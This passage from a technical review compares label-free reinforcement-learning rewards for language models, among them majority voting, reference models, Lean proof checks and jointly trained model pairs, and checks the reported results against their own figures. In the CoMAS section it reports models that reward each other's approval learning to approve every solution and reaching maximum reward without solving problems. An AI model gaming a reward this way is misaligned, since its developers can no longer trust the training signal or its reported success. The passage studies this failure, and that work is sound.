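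This carries over only partly to mathematics problems. A ten-word transcript with one wrong word still gives useful guidance on the other nine, while a wrong final answer gives none. The same protection still applied in the earlier example, though, where a reference that wrongly answered 20 was harmless because no rollout matched it. The speech results also confirm that a reward can't teach what the policy never produces. In Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Serbian, the English-trained policy wrote English-looking approximations, so Kumar and colleagues had to use supervised fine-tuning first. They didn't compare the outside models with a self-consistency reward, so it's unclear how much the outside models themselves added.

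### A reference that scores open-ended text

Most of these rewards need a final answer to compare. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, instead reward each token (a word or part of a word) in the policy's response with the logarithm of the probability that a frozen reference model gives it, so text that the reference model is likely to write scores well. They trained policies of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on general instructions. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged pairs of responses to 805 test prompts.

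With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy, the judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one as follows, where 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Reference | Preferred to the untrained policy |
|---|---|
| Random, untrained network | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, the largest reference | 70.0% |

The outside reference did better than a copy of the policy, and this comparison is a fair test of what another model adds. But more than a quarter of the gain over 50 per cent also appeared with a reference with no knowledge, so part of the gain has little to do with quality. In a separate comparison, rewarding the policy's own confidence gave 58.0 per cent, against 71.4 per cent for an outside reference. This comparison contradicts the paper's list of limitations, which states that Gorbett and Shirazi did not run the confidence method.

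The gains are also modest. Gorbett and Shirazi describe their trained OLMo policy as matching a version OLMo's developers trained on human-style preference data, but the judges preferred theirs only 44 per cent of the time. Since the reward is higher for text that resembles the reference's own, it may partly teach style. Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges favour models similar to themselves, so human ratings would be a better test.

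### Requiring a proof before the reward

The main method in Chen and colleagues adds a check to catch mistakes that every voter shares. The policy's own rollouts vote on an answer, and the winning answer earns a reward only if Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step, verifies a proof of it. The same check could follow a vote by outside reference models.

1. The policy writes eight rollouts, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
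2. One language model translates the problem and the candidate answer into a formal statement in Lean, with up to eight attempts.
3. Another model checks that the statement means the same as the original problem.
4. A third model tries up to 16 times to write a proof, and Lean checks each attempt.
5. If a proof passes, every rollout with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

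The proof may fail because the answer is wrong, or because the models couldn't translate the problem or find a proof. When it fails, a fallback called ResZero (residual zero) penalises the majority answer slightly and divides positive and negative rewards among the remaining answers so that the rewards sum to zero. In the earlier example, the policy answered 12, 12, 12 and 15. If no proof of 12 passes, GRPO turns the ResZero rewards into advantages of −0.58 for each 12 and +1.73 for the 15, the same advantages an answer key would produce if 15 were correct.

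The fallback is less convincing when the answers are more varied. Chen and colleagues give an example in which four rollouts choose one answer, three choose another and one chooses a third. With the penalty setting from their experiments, the advantages are about −0.02 for the majority, +0.84 for the runner-up and −2.42 for the lone answer. The rule strongly rewards the runner-up with no evidence that it is right. Lean confirmed 88 per cent of correct candidates, so roughly one correct majority in eight goes to the fallback, where a rival answer gets a larger reward. If all eight rollouts agree and the proof fails, every reward is zero and the policy doesn't change, so the method can't undo a complete collapse.

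Proof checking didn't remove wrong rewards either. Of the answers it approved, 84.5 per cent were correct, compared with 75.9 per cent of those approved by a 72B model acting as judge. Lean's logic is sound, but a faulty translation into Lean can turn a wrong answer into a true statement about a different problem. Proof checking also tripled the time for an early training step, from about 100 to 300 seconds, although stored results reduce the added time in later steps.

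On the same five mathematics tests, the method averaged 39.1, 32.8 and 46.9 per cent for the three policies in the table above. This beat both runs that used the policy's own majority vote and was about level with training to match the 72B model's answers (39.1, 33.2 and 45.6). Chen and colleagues call their method the best without labels, but they group the 72B reference with supervised training, although it needs no human answers either. A variant that gave no reward when the proof failed averaged 36.1, 31.1 and 45.7, so for the 7B policy most of the gain over majority voting came from the proof requirement.

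They also trained Qwen2.5-14B directly on the test problems, as TTRL does. This is one of the few results for a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 49.8 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for majority voting. The gain on each AIME set was two problems out of 30.

In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, at most 9.3 per cent of groups had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct rollout. In most of the other groups with a wrong majority, no rollout was correct, so a better way of counting votes would not have helped.

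Proof checking works only where a model can state the problem formally. The translator produced valid Lean statements for 97 per cent of one set of competition problems but only 67 per cent of AIME 2025, and most questions in science, law or medicine can't be stated this way. Even if the GPQA questions could be, proof checking might not have caught the unanimous errors on them. A proof that the enthalpy is 1,900 kJ per mole could be valid, because the models' mistake was to misread which unit the question wanted.

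## Reinforcement learning with several models trained together

Because a frozen reference can't improve, developers may prefer to train several models at once on the same problems, with each model serving as both a policy and a reference for the others. The two main experiments of this kind reward agreement, one with a pooled vote and the other with a peer vote. The key baseline for both is TTRL, which trains each model alone on its own majority answer.

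### One pseudo-label for four models

Yuan and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback (RLCCF). They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from four developers: Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B, InternLM3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data were 700 problems from the MATH training set, 100 from each of its seven subject areas, without their answers. Each problem goes through these steps:

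1. Each model writes 16 solutions, which gives 64 in total.
2. A pooled vote, with each model's samples weighted by its self-consistency, sets one pseudo-label for all four models.
3. GRPO updates each model on its own 16 rollouts, rewarding those that match the pseudo-label.

The weighting gives confident models extra influence, because a model's most common answer counts in proportion to the square of the model's self-consistency. Suppose one model gives the same answer in 12 of its 16 samples, and another gives a different answer in 8 of 16. An unweighted vote counts 12 against 8, a ratio of 1.5. The weighted vote counts 12 × 0.75 = 9 against 8 × 0.5 = 4, a ratio of 2.25.

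Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 16.7 per cent over the untrained models, compared with 13.6 per cent for TTRL alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Pooled vote, unweighted | Pooled vote, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
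| InternLM3-8B | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Mean of the four | 30.8 | 35.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Joint vote of the four | 48.7 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 50.9 |

The pooled vote improved the models by 0.9 points more on average than TTRL, in which each model votes with itself. GLM and Llama, the two weakest models after TTRL, gained about 1.5 points each from the pooled vote, and the other two gained almost nothing. Without the weighting, the pooled vote was only 0.2 points better than TTRL on average, and it was worse for Qwen and InternLM. So the benefit came more from giving confident models more weight than from adding other models.

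On AIME 2024, the weighted vote did slightly worse than TTRL for Qwen (11.5 against 12.2 per cent) and GLM (11.2 against 11.4). Each model answered each of the 30 problems 32 times, so these losses amount to seven and two answers out of 960. They are too small to be evidence against the method, but the gains of 0.3 and 0.15 points for Qwen and InternLM are no more convincing.

Yuan and colleagues put most stress on the accuracy of the joint vote of all four models, which rose from 48.7 to 50.9 per cent with RLCCF and fell to 48.1 with TTRL. If TTRL makes each model more certain of its own mistakes, the models could become less able to correct each other in a vote. In one example from the paper, the TTRL models settled on different answers and their joint answer was wrong, while the RLCCF models all settled on the right one.

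The evidence for a general effect is weak, though. The joint score weights the four tests equally, so a single AIME problem is worth 0.8 points, more than the entire decline under TTRL. Most of the 2.8-point gap between the two methods comes from one AIME problem and five AMC problems (the AMC percentages imply a set of 83). The untrained models' joint vote was also far more accurate than a single answer from any trained model. A developer who can run all four models may therefore gain more from having the untrained models vote than from training one of them.

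RLCCF gave slightly better results than TTRL with a quarter of the sampling when all four models were trained. TTRL drew 64 samples per problem from each model to set that model's pseudo-label, or 256 in total. RLCCF drew 16 from each model and pooled those 64 samples to set the pseudo-label for all four. With RLCCF, though, a developer who wants to improve only one model has to train, or at least run, three others.

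The experiment provides little evidence about collapse because each model received only about 260 updates, from three passes through 700 problems in batches of eight. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after 400 to 600 steps. Yuan and colleagues do show that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose during training and stayed above TTRL's. They also compared their method with Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident about each token. Training with Intuitor reduced Llama's average score to 2.2 per cent, even though Yuan and colleagues reported its best checkpoint.

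A smaller experiment paired two specialists, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on a mixture of 100 mathematics and 100 programming problems. Each model alone did well in its own field and poorly in the other, while the pair improved steadily in both. The two models come from the same family, so their different strengths are due to later training. When models have such distinct skills, confidence is probably a good guide to which one to trust. The four general models in the main experiment differed less in their skills.

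### Two models that label for each other

Yang and colleagues use a peer vote instead. Each of their two pairs joins a Qwen2.5 model to a Llama model of similar size: the 3B Qwen model learns with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the 7B one with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training problems came from the three hardest of the five levels in MATH. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 problems.
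2. Each model independently writes 12 solutions to every problem, without seeing the other's work.
3. For each problem, take the most common final answer among each model's 12. If two answers tie, use the one that appeared first.
4. Reward the Qwen model's rollouts for matching Llama's majority answer, and Llama's rollouts for matching Qwen's.
5. After computing all the rewards, update each model separately with GRPO.

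The models share no parameters and exchange only their majority answers. The full version, Co-RL+, also gives one of the two models a rephrased copy of each question, so the models differ in both family and question wording.

After two passes through the training problems, Yang and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks. Three are mathematics tests (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC), three are programming tests (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench), and one is GPQA. They compared Co-RL+ with TTRL and three other methods that need no answer key:

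- RENT rewards a policy for low entropy, meaning that it concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens.
- Intuitor rewards a similar kind of confidence, measured as the distance from a uniform distribution over all tokens.
- The model-side method from *Co-rewarding* takes its target from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The copy's parameters are a moving average of the policy's, which follows the policy quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

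The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four trained models.

| Reward | Seven benchmarks | MATH-500 only |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| RENT | 46.2 | 57.6 |
| Intuitor | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| Slowly updated copy | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| Policy's own majority (TTRL) | 47.9 | 60.5 |
| Ground-truth reward | 48.9 | 62.1 |
| Peer vote (Co-RL+) | 49.8 | 63.5 |

Co-RL+ raised the four models' scores by 3.0 to 7.9 points, with an average of 5.8, and TTRL's average gain was about two thirds of that. The peer vote therefore added about two points to the gain from self-reward, compared with 0.9 for the pooled vote. These two increases come from different benchmarks, models and training lengths, so they don't show that peer votes are better. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of vote on the same models and problems.

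The gain over TTRL averaged 2.3 points over the three mathematics tests and about 1 point over the three programming tests. It was largest on GPQA, at 3.7 points, but scores there stayed close to chance. Training used only mathematics problems, so any improvement in programming or science had to carry over from mathematics. The gain also varied between models, from 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

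### The same budget with and without a partner

Joint training uses two models, so comparing it with one model trained alone would be unfair. Yang and colleagues therefore trained both members of each pair separately with TTRL on the same problems. For every method, they took a majority vote over eight answers per test problem, either all from a single model or four from each member of a pair. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC, in per cent.

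| Voters | Each trained alone with TTRL | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| Both 3B models | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 69.7 | 72.3 |

The jointly trained models were ahead in every row, so the gain isn't simply due to a second model's computing time or to voting at the end. This comparison is the best control in either experiment. It doesn't establish how much a developer should spend on a second model, since the developer could instead do a longer or larger run of the first.

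The largest gap, 10 points for Llama-3.2-3B, should be treated with some caution. Most of it comes from GSM8K, where the TTRL-trained model scored 65.7 per cent with a vote of eight answers but 77.9 per cent in the main comparison. Voting normally raises accuracy, so the two scores probably come from different runs, or from different points in the same run. Without that row, the gains for single models are 0.3, 2.0 and 3.1 points.

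On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B scored four points higher with joint training than with TTRL (72.8 against 68.8), but Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same with both (80.0 against 80.2).

### Late collapse

The difference between the methods is much larger at the end of training. TTRL's accuracy collapsed late in the run for Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily for Llama-3.1-8B, and both models finished about 22 points behind their jointly trained versions on MATH-500. TTRL's pseudo-labels also became less accurate, which fits the feedback loop that Pan and colleagues described.

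The confidence rewards failed more obviously. With RENT, the spread of rewards fell towards zero and responses grew to the 3,072-token limit, after which accuracy collapsed. Intuitor's rewards also lost much of their variation. Joint training kept the rewards varied, response lengths fairly steady and accuracy rising in all four models.

The two models had not become alike by the end of these runs. Under Co-RL+, their majority answers still matched on only about 60 per cent of problems. But the runs made only two passes through the data, which may be too few for the models to converge as the classifiers in co-training did. If they did converge, they might be expected to behave like one model training on itself. Under the theorem in the same paper, a pair can also settle on a shared wrong answer, so a partner makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

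The main results don't seem to reflect this collapse. If TTRL ended training 22 points behind Co-RL+ on MATH-500, it should have scored about 54 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, but the main comparison lists 74.4, only two points behind. That score must come from an earlier checkpoint or another run. Yang and colleagues say they used the best checkpoint before collapse for one TTRL result, with the Granite model in a later experiment, but they give no general rule for choosing checkpoints.

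The choice matters because a developer needs some known answers to find the best checkpoint. With a small validation set and early stopping, training with a partner model seems to add about two points. With no known answers, it may prevent a loss of 20 points or more. Protection against collapse is therefore the stronger argument for joint training in a field without an answer key, provided that this protection continues in longer runs.

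### The comparison with ground-truth reward

Yang and colleagues report that Co-RL+ beat the ground-truth reward for all four models. It would be surprising if pseudo-labels, some of them wrong, taught a policy more than correct answers did. MATH-500 is the closest test to the training problems, and there the results in per cent were:

| Model | TTRL | Ground-truth reward | Co-RL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
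| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.2 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 53.2 | 55.6 |

Co-RL+ solved 7 to 12 more problems out of 500 for three models, and two fewer for Qwen2.5-7B. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so none of these gaps is convincing by itself. Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each model, and the only repeats they describe are three evaluation seeds on AMC. Chen and colleagues' two runs of what should have been the same majority reward differed by almost 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

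The ground-truth run for Qwen2.5-3B also looks unusually weak. TTRL beat it on MATH-500 and by four points on GSM8K, even though TTRL trains on the policy's own guesses at the correct answers. An unlucky run would be a simpler explanation than guesses being better training targets than correct answers.

Of the seven benchmarks, GPQA contributes most to Co-RL+'s lead over ground-truth reward, at 2.7 points on average. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25 per cent, and the four untrained models scored between 21 and 26. After training, the scores ranged from 22 to 31 for Co-RL+ and from 21 to 30 for ground-truth reward. With scores this close to chance on 198 questions, the lead is weak evidence of better science reasoning. Without GPQA, the average lead across the benchmarks falls from about 0.9 points to 0.6, and ground-truth reward is 0.7 points ahead for Qwen2.5-7B.

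The comparison also mixes two changes, because Co-RL+ trained one model of each pair on rephrased questions and the ground-truth runs didn't use them. A ground-truth run with the same questions would show whether the partner's answers or the more varied questions made the difference.

In other experiments, training with the answer key gave better results. *Co-rewarding*, whose training recipe Yang and colleagues followed, reports these scores, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

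| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 27.8 |
| Policy's own majority | 79.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 89.8 |
| Slowly updated copy | 80.8 | 53.5 | 14.5 | 92.4 |
| Ground-truth reward | 82.6 | 54.2 | 17.2 | 87.3 |

The version trained with the ground-truth reward scored highest on the three harder tests but lowest of the three trained versions on GSM8K, the easiest. The untrained model scored 27.8 per cent on GSM8K, far below its score on the much harder MATH-500, so it probably lost marks for how it presented its answers. Some of the gain on GSM8K therefore probably comes from better formatting, which a model can learn without correct labels.

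Scoring single answers may also miss part of the benefit of training with an answer key. Wilson and colleagues compared ground-truth rewards with rewards for matching the policy's own majority answer, and measured how often the policy's majority answer was right on problems outside the training set. Ground-truth training ended with the higher score. Majority training mainly made single answers match the policy's majority answer more often. Most of Yang and colleagues' scores are for single answers, and their test with eight votes per problem doesn't include a ground-truth run.

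On held-out problems where the policy's majority answer was wrong before majority training, training corrected it about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would have. The policy was voting only with itself, but the result suggests that rewards computed without an answer key can do more than make a model confident.

These results support a more modest claim than Yang and colleagues make. In mathematics, for models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with a partner can work almost as well as training with an answer key. Any measured advantage over the answer key is within the noise of single runs.

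### A third model

Yang and colleagues also trained three models at a time, arranged in a ring. Each ring contained Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and one of Qwen3-1.7B, Phi-4-mini or Granite-3.3-2B. The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks, in per cent. The first two rows come from the ring with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Ground-truth reward | Ring of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
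| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1 | 47.3 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.7 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 36.6 | 38.8 | 39.5 | 40.3 |

The ring beat TTRL by 1.1 points on average, and four of the five models gained. These experiments extend the result to two more developers, Microsoft (Phi) and IBM (Granite). TTRL collapsed with Granite, and the table gives its score at the best checkpoint before the collapse.

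The results give little reason to add a third model. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 46.6 per cent in the three-model ring, the same as when they were a pair in Co-RL+. Qwen did worse with three models and Llama did better. The pair also had rephrased questions, so this isn't a clean comparison of group sizes.

A ring of three also differs from a panel of three because each target still comes from a single model's vote, so the third model never confirms or overrules the second. The ring therefore lacks the requirement that several models agree on an answer, which made Liu's frozen panel informative. A ring could instead slow the return of a model's own mistakes, since they have to pass through two other models first, but the results can't show whether that happens.

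### Questions with images

Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, are a second test of joint training. Yang and colleagues paired the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL with the 2B version of InternVL3.5, and the 7B version with the 8B one. They trained each pair separately on two sets of mathematics problems with images, called open-r1 and MMR1, and used four benchmarks of visual mathematics. Here the models came from different families, and none of them had rephrased questions. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

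| Model and training set | Untrained | TTRL | Ground-truth reward | Peer vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, open-r1 | 39.7 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MMR1 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 44.1 | 42.9 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, open-r1 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, MMR1 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open-r1 | 51.9 | 48.0 | 52.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMR1 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
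| InternVL3.5-8B, open-r1 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMR1 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.2 |

The peer vote beat TTRL in six of the eight cases, and its average gain over TTRL across all eight was 1.4 points. Almost 60 per cent of that gain comes from one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B on open-r1, where TTRL left the model worse than it was before training. The average gain over the other seven cases was about 0.7 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had a partner that was about 20 points more accurate, so its gains may come as much from the partner being stronger as from it being a different model.

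Co-RL's lead over ground-truth reward depended heavily on who ran the baseline. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues used published figures for MM-UPT, a version of TTRL for vision-language models, which trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same MMR1 data. Co-RL scored 55.2 per cent, two points above the published figure of 53.2 for both MM-UPT and ground-truth reward. When Yang and colleagues ran the ground-truth baseline themselves, under their own evaluation, Co-RL's lead over it on the same model and data was 0.1 points.

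### Models that discuss and judge each other

Some methods train models together by having them talk. The reward then depends on a judgement of what they write, so it isn't an agreement reward. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct through a discussion without an answer key. For each question, the system picks a copy at random for each of three tasks:

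1. The first writes a solution, after reading the most recent part of the discussion.
2. The second writes a critique, with instructions to look for flaws.
3. The third reads both and gives a score of 3 if the solution is correct, 2 if it has minor flaws, or 1 if it contains a fatal mistake.

If the score is s, the solution earns (s − 1)/2 and the critique earns (3 − s)/2. A correct solution gets 1 and its critique gets 0, while a solution with a fatal mistake gets 0 and its critique gets 1. The two rewards always add to 1, so the solver and the critic compete. The scorer gets no reward for its verdict, but loses a point if it breaks the required format. Because the choice is random, one copy sometimes judges its own solution.

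Xue and colleagues trained on 2,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science. When each model then answered alone, CoMAS raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over seven benchmarks, compared with 0.8 for TTRL. The comparison favours CoMAS because TTRL's majority voting can't handle programs or free-form science answers in their set-up, so TTRL received dummy rewards on 1,400 of the 2,000 tasks. On MATH-500, where TTRL could work as intended, it gained 2.0 points and CoMAS gained 1.4.

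The largest reported gain is 19.8 points, on GSM8K with the AutoGen system for combining several agents. One untrained model answering alone scored 84.0 per cent, and using AutoGen lowered accuracy to 52.6. Training raised it to 72.4, still well below the single model's score, so the training repaired a poor arrangement more than it improved problem-solving.

The experiments that removed parts of the method are the most useful for understanding agreement rewards. Without the separate scorer, the critics judged solutions directly and were rewarded for being consistent with each other. The models learned to approve every solution, and the average reward climbed towards its maximum of 1. Without the critic, the models judged solutions more and more harshly. Both versions ended up worse than the untrained model. Models that reward each other's approval can therefore earn the maximum reward without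 solving any problems, which is a form of collapse that involves several models. A peer vote makes this harder because neither model sees the other's answers while solving the problem.

Performance improved as the number of copies rose from one to four. Pairing Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worked better than using two copies of the Qwen model, which suggests that a judge from another model family helps even when the reward is a score rather than a match.

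Yang and colleagues compared Co-RL with the published CoMAS results on the same model, prompts and tests. Co-RL averaged 63.0 per cent against 58.9 for CoMAS, and scored 68.6 against 55.8 on MATH-500. But the two systems differ in several ways. Co-RL used a partner from another family and trained with GRPO, while CoMAS used four copies of one model and trained with REINFORCE++. The result favours the Co-RL recipe as a whole, but does not show that matching answers is better than judging them.

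The same comparison includes *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), which needs more supervision than its place among these methods suggests. *MAPoRL* trains small models to debate. Two copies of Phi-3-mini, a 3.4-billion-parameter model, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over three turns. A separate network, the verifier, scores each answer by estimating the chance that it is correct. Each answer's reward combines its own score with the scores of all the models' answers in later turns, so a model is also rewarded for helping the others.

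The verifier learns from questions with known answers. Park and colleagues used 7,463 problems from GSM8K and 10,000 from ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Xue and colleagues tested a version, which Yang and colleagues cite, with a rule-based answer checker in place of the verifier. Its results therefore can't show what models achieve without an answer key.

MAPoRL also teaches a different skill. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of groups of three models on GSM8K. The trained group was trained only on ANLI.

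| Group | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| Trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |

The untrained group got worse by the third turn while the trained group got better, so the models had learned to use each other's answers in a way that carried over to a new kind of problem. Training hardly changed the models' scores when they answered alone. The untrained model scored 60.9 per cent on GSM8K, and models trained on that benchmark scored 60.4 and 61.1. This is partly because Park and colleagues left the first turn untrained so that any gain would come from the discussion.

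Fine-tuning on good debates didn't produce the same skill. Park and colleagues collected 12,800 debates between untrained models and kept the best 10 per cent, all of which ended with the right answer. Training on them lowered accuracy by 11 points in the second and third turns.

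## Experiments on choosing reference models by family, size and checkpoint

Joint training can beat self-reward, but a developer still has to choose a partner model. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that keep the method the same and change only the models in the group. Liu ran several with fixed panels, and Yang and colleagues ran others with pairs of models in training.

### Error correlation by type of panel

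Liu compared repeated samples from one model, three sizes of one family (Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-235B), and four models from different developers. The table gives the average error correlation between pairs. The last column uses the effective-voters formula to convert that average into the number of independent voters equivalent to a panel of four.

| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean | Effective voters out of four |
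|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, resampled | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Three sizes of one family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 1.7 |

Even four models from four developers are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters. Using different models instead of repeated samples adds the equivalent of about a third of a voter, and models from a single family can provide most of that gain.

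The extra benefit of mixing families depends on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The same-family panel had less correlated errors than the mixed panel on GSM8K, GPQA and AIME 2025. Without AIME 2024, the average error correlation is 0.49 for both panels and 0.66 for repeated samples.

Unequal strength can also lower the error correlation between models without making a panel more useful. Suppose one model solves 70 per cent of problems and another solves 50 per cent, all of which the stronger model also solves. Their error correlation is only 0.65, although the weaker model never corrects the stronger one. Models of different sizes can therefore look more independent than they are.

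### How much each panel member matters

The error correlations are consistent with Liu's matched-accuracy test, in which voting across different models clearly beat voting across repeated samples of one model on AIME 2024 but barely did on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Using different model families instead of repeated samples lowers the error correlation by 0.35 on AIME 2024, but by only 0.11 on AIME 2025 and 0.14 on GPQA.

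The one advantage of repeated samples from one model on AIME 2024 was that the strength of their agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among different models did. The difference was 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's consistency with itself may therefore help a developer choose training problems, even if another model supplies the target.

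Larger panels were more accurate. Averaged over all possible panels from Liu's pool, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 41 per cent with two models to 73 per cent with six. This gain is bigger than the effective-voters figures suggest, because the formula ignores the fact that wrong answers are spread across different values. On GSM8K, accuracy was already high and rose only from 96 to 99 per cent.

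The full panel of four models solved 70 per cent of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Kimi-K2.5 was removed, but rose to 77 per cent when either Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 was removed. DeepSeek was much stronger than Qwen on these problems, so a model's strength didn't predict its value to the panel. Liu concludes that the panel doesn't depend on any single model, but a loss of six problems out of 30 suggests that membership matters a lot on hard problems, or that 30 problems are too few to tell. On the easier tests, removing any one model changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

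Liu also formed every panel of two to five models from the pool and measured how much each gained over its best member. Panels with less correlated errors gained more. The strength of this correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.66 across benchmarks, so error correlation explains roughly 10 to 44 per cent of the variation in gains. The panels share members, so this is weaker evidence than the same number of independent panels would provide.

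In another test, a panel with two models from one developer did about as well as a panel with models from three developers. Liu had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking choose among Qwen3-235B's solutions. This panel's scores on the seven benchmarks were within 3.3 points of the default panel's, and the largest difference was one AIME problem. The new members were stronger, which may have made up for the loss of variety.

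### Two copies of one model or two families

A policy in training needs the fewest extra resources when its partner is a second copy of itself. The copies start with identical parameters but sample different rollouts, so they receive different targets and diverge. Yang and colleagues trained a pair of copies for each of their four models and compared these pairs with the mixed pairs of Qwen and Llama models.

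At the end of training, the copies' majority answers matched on 79.8 per cent of problems, and the mixed pairs' on 68.4 per cent. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong. The mixed pairs could therefore still expose errors on 31.6 per cent of problems, compared with 20.2 per cent for the copies.

Accuracy rose with each source of difference that Yang and colleagues added. It was higher with a separately trained copy than with TTRL, higher again with a partner from another family, and highest when one partner also read rephrased questions. Co-RL+ gained 1.9 points over TTRL across these three steps, an average of about 0.6 points per step, which is too small to trust from single runs.

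The theorem for two models that train each other predicts no gain from copies, because the copies start with the same chance of solving any given problem. The observed gain may arise because a copy's target comes from fresh rollouts, so no rollout counts toward its own target. Training one policy on the majority answer from a second batch of its own rollouts would test this.

Qwen2.5-7B gives the fairest test of family, because Yang and colleagues trained it with two partners of similar strength. Before training, the partners Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.1 and 44.7 per cent on the seven benchmarks. The 7B policy reached 54.9 per cent with TTRL, 57.4 with the Qwen partner and 58.2 with the Llama partner. The gain over TTRL with the Qwen partner, which is from the policy's own family, was about three quarters of the gain with the Llama partner.

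Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between disagreement at the end of training and the gain over TTRL. It covers twelve runs, made up of four models in three set-ups, and measures whether each model gained more in the set-ups where it disagreed more with its partner. The result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but it doesn't show that disagreement caused the gains:

- The set-ups changed more than disagreement. A new family also brought a partner of different strength, and rephrasing gave one model more varied training questions.
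- The two members of a mixed pair share a training run and a level of agreement, so the twelve results probably come from only eight separate runs.
- A partner that answered at random would disagree almost all the time and teach nothing.

### Predicting wrong matches before training

Yang and colleagues also measured how much the models' errors overlapped before any reinforcement learning. Each model answered 500 problems from the three hardest levels of MATH, once each. Across twelve pairs, exactly one answer was right on 29 to 33 per cent of problems when the models came from different families, and on 19 to 25 per cent when they came from the same family or the answers were two samples from one model.

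That measure counts the problems where one model could correct the other, but an agreement reward does harm when both models give the same wrong answer. The table shows both kinds of problem as percentages. The last column is the share of matching answers that are wrong, which is how often a reward of 1 would be a mistake. That column and the partners' accuracies are calculated from Yang and colleagues' figures.

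| Policy | Partner | Partner's accuracy | Exactly one right | Same wrong answer | Matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Itself, resampled | 53 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 52 | 24.2 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
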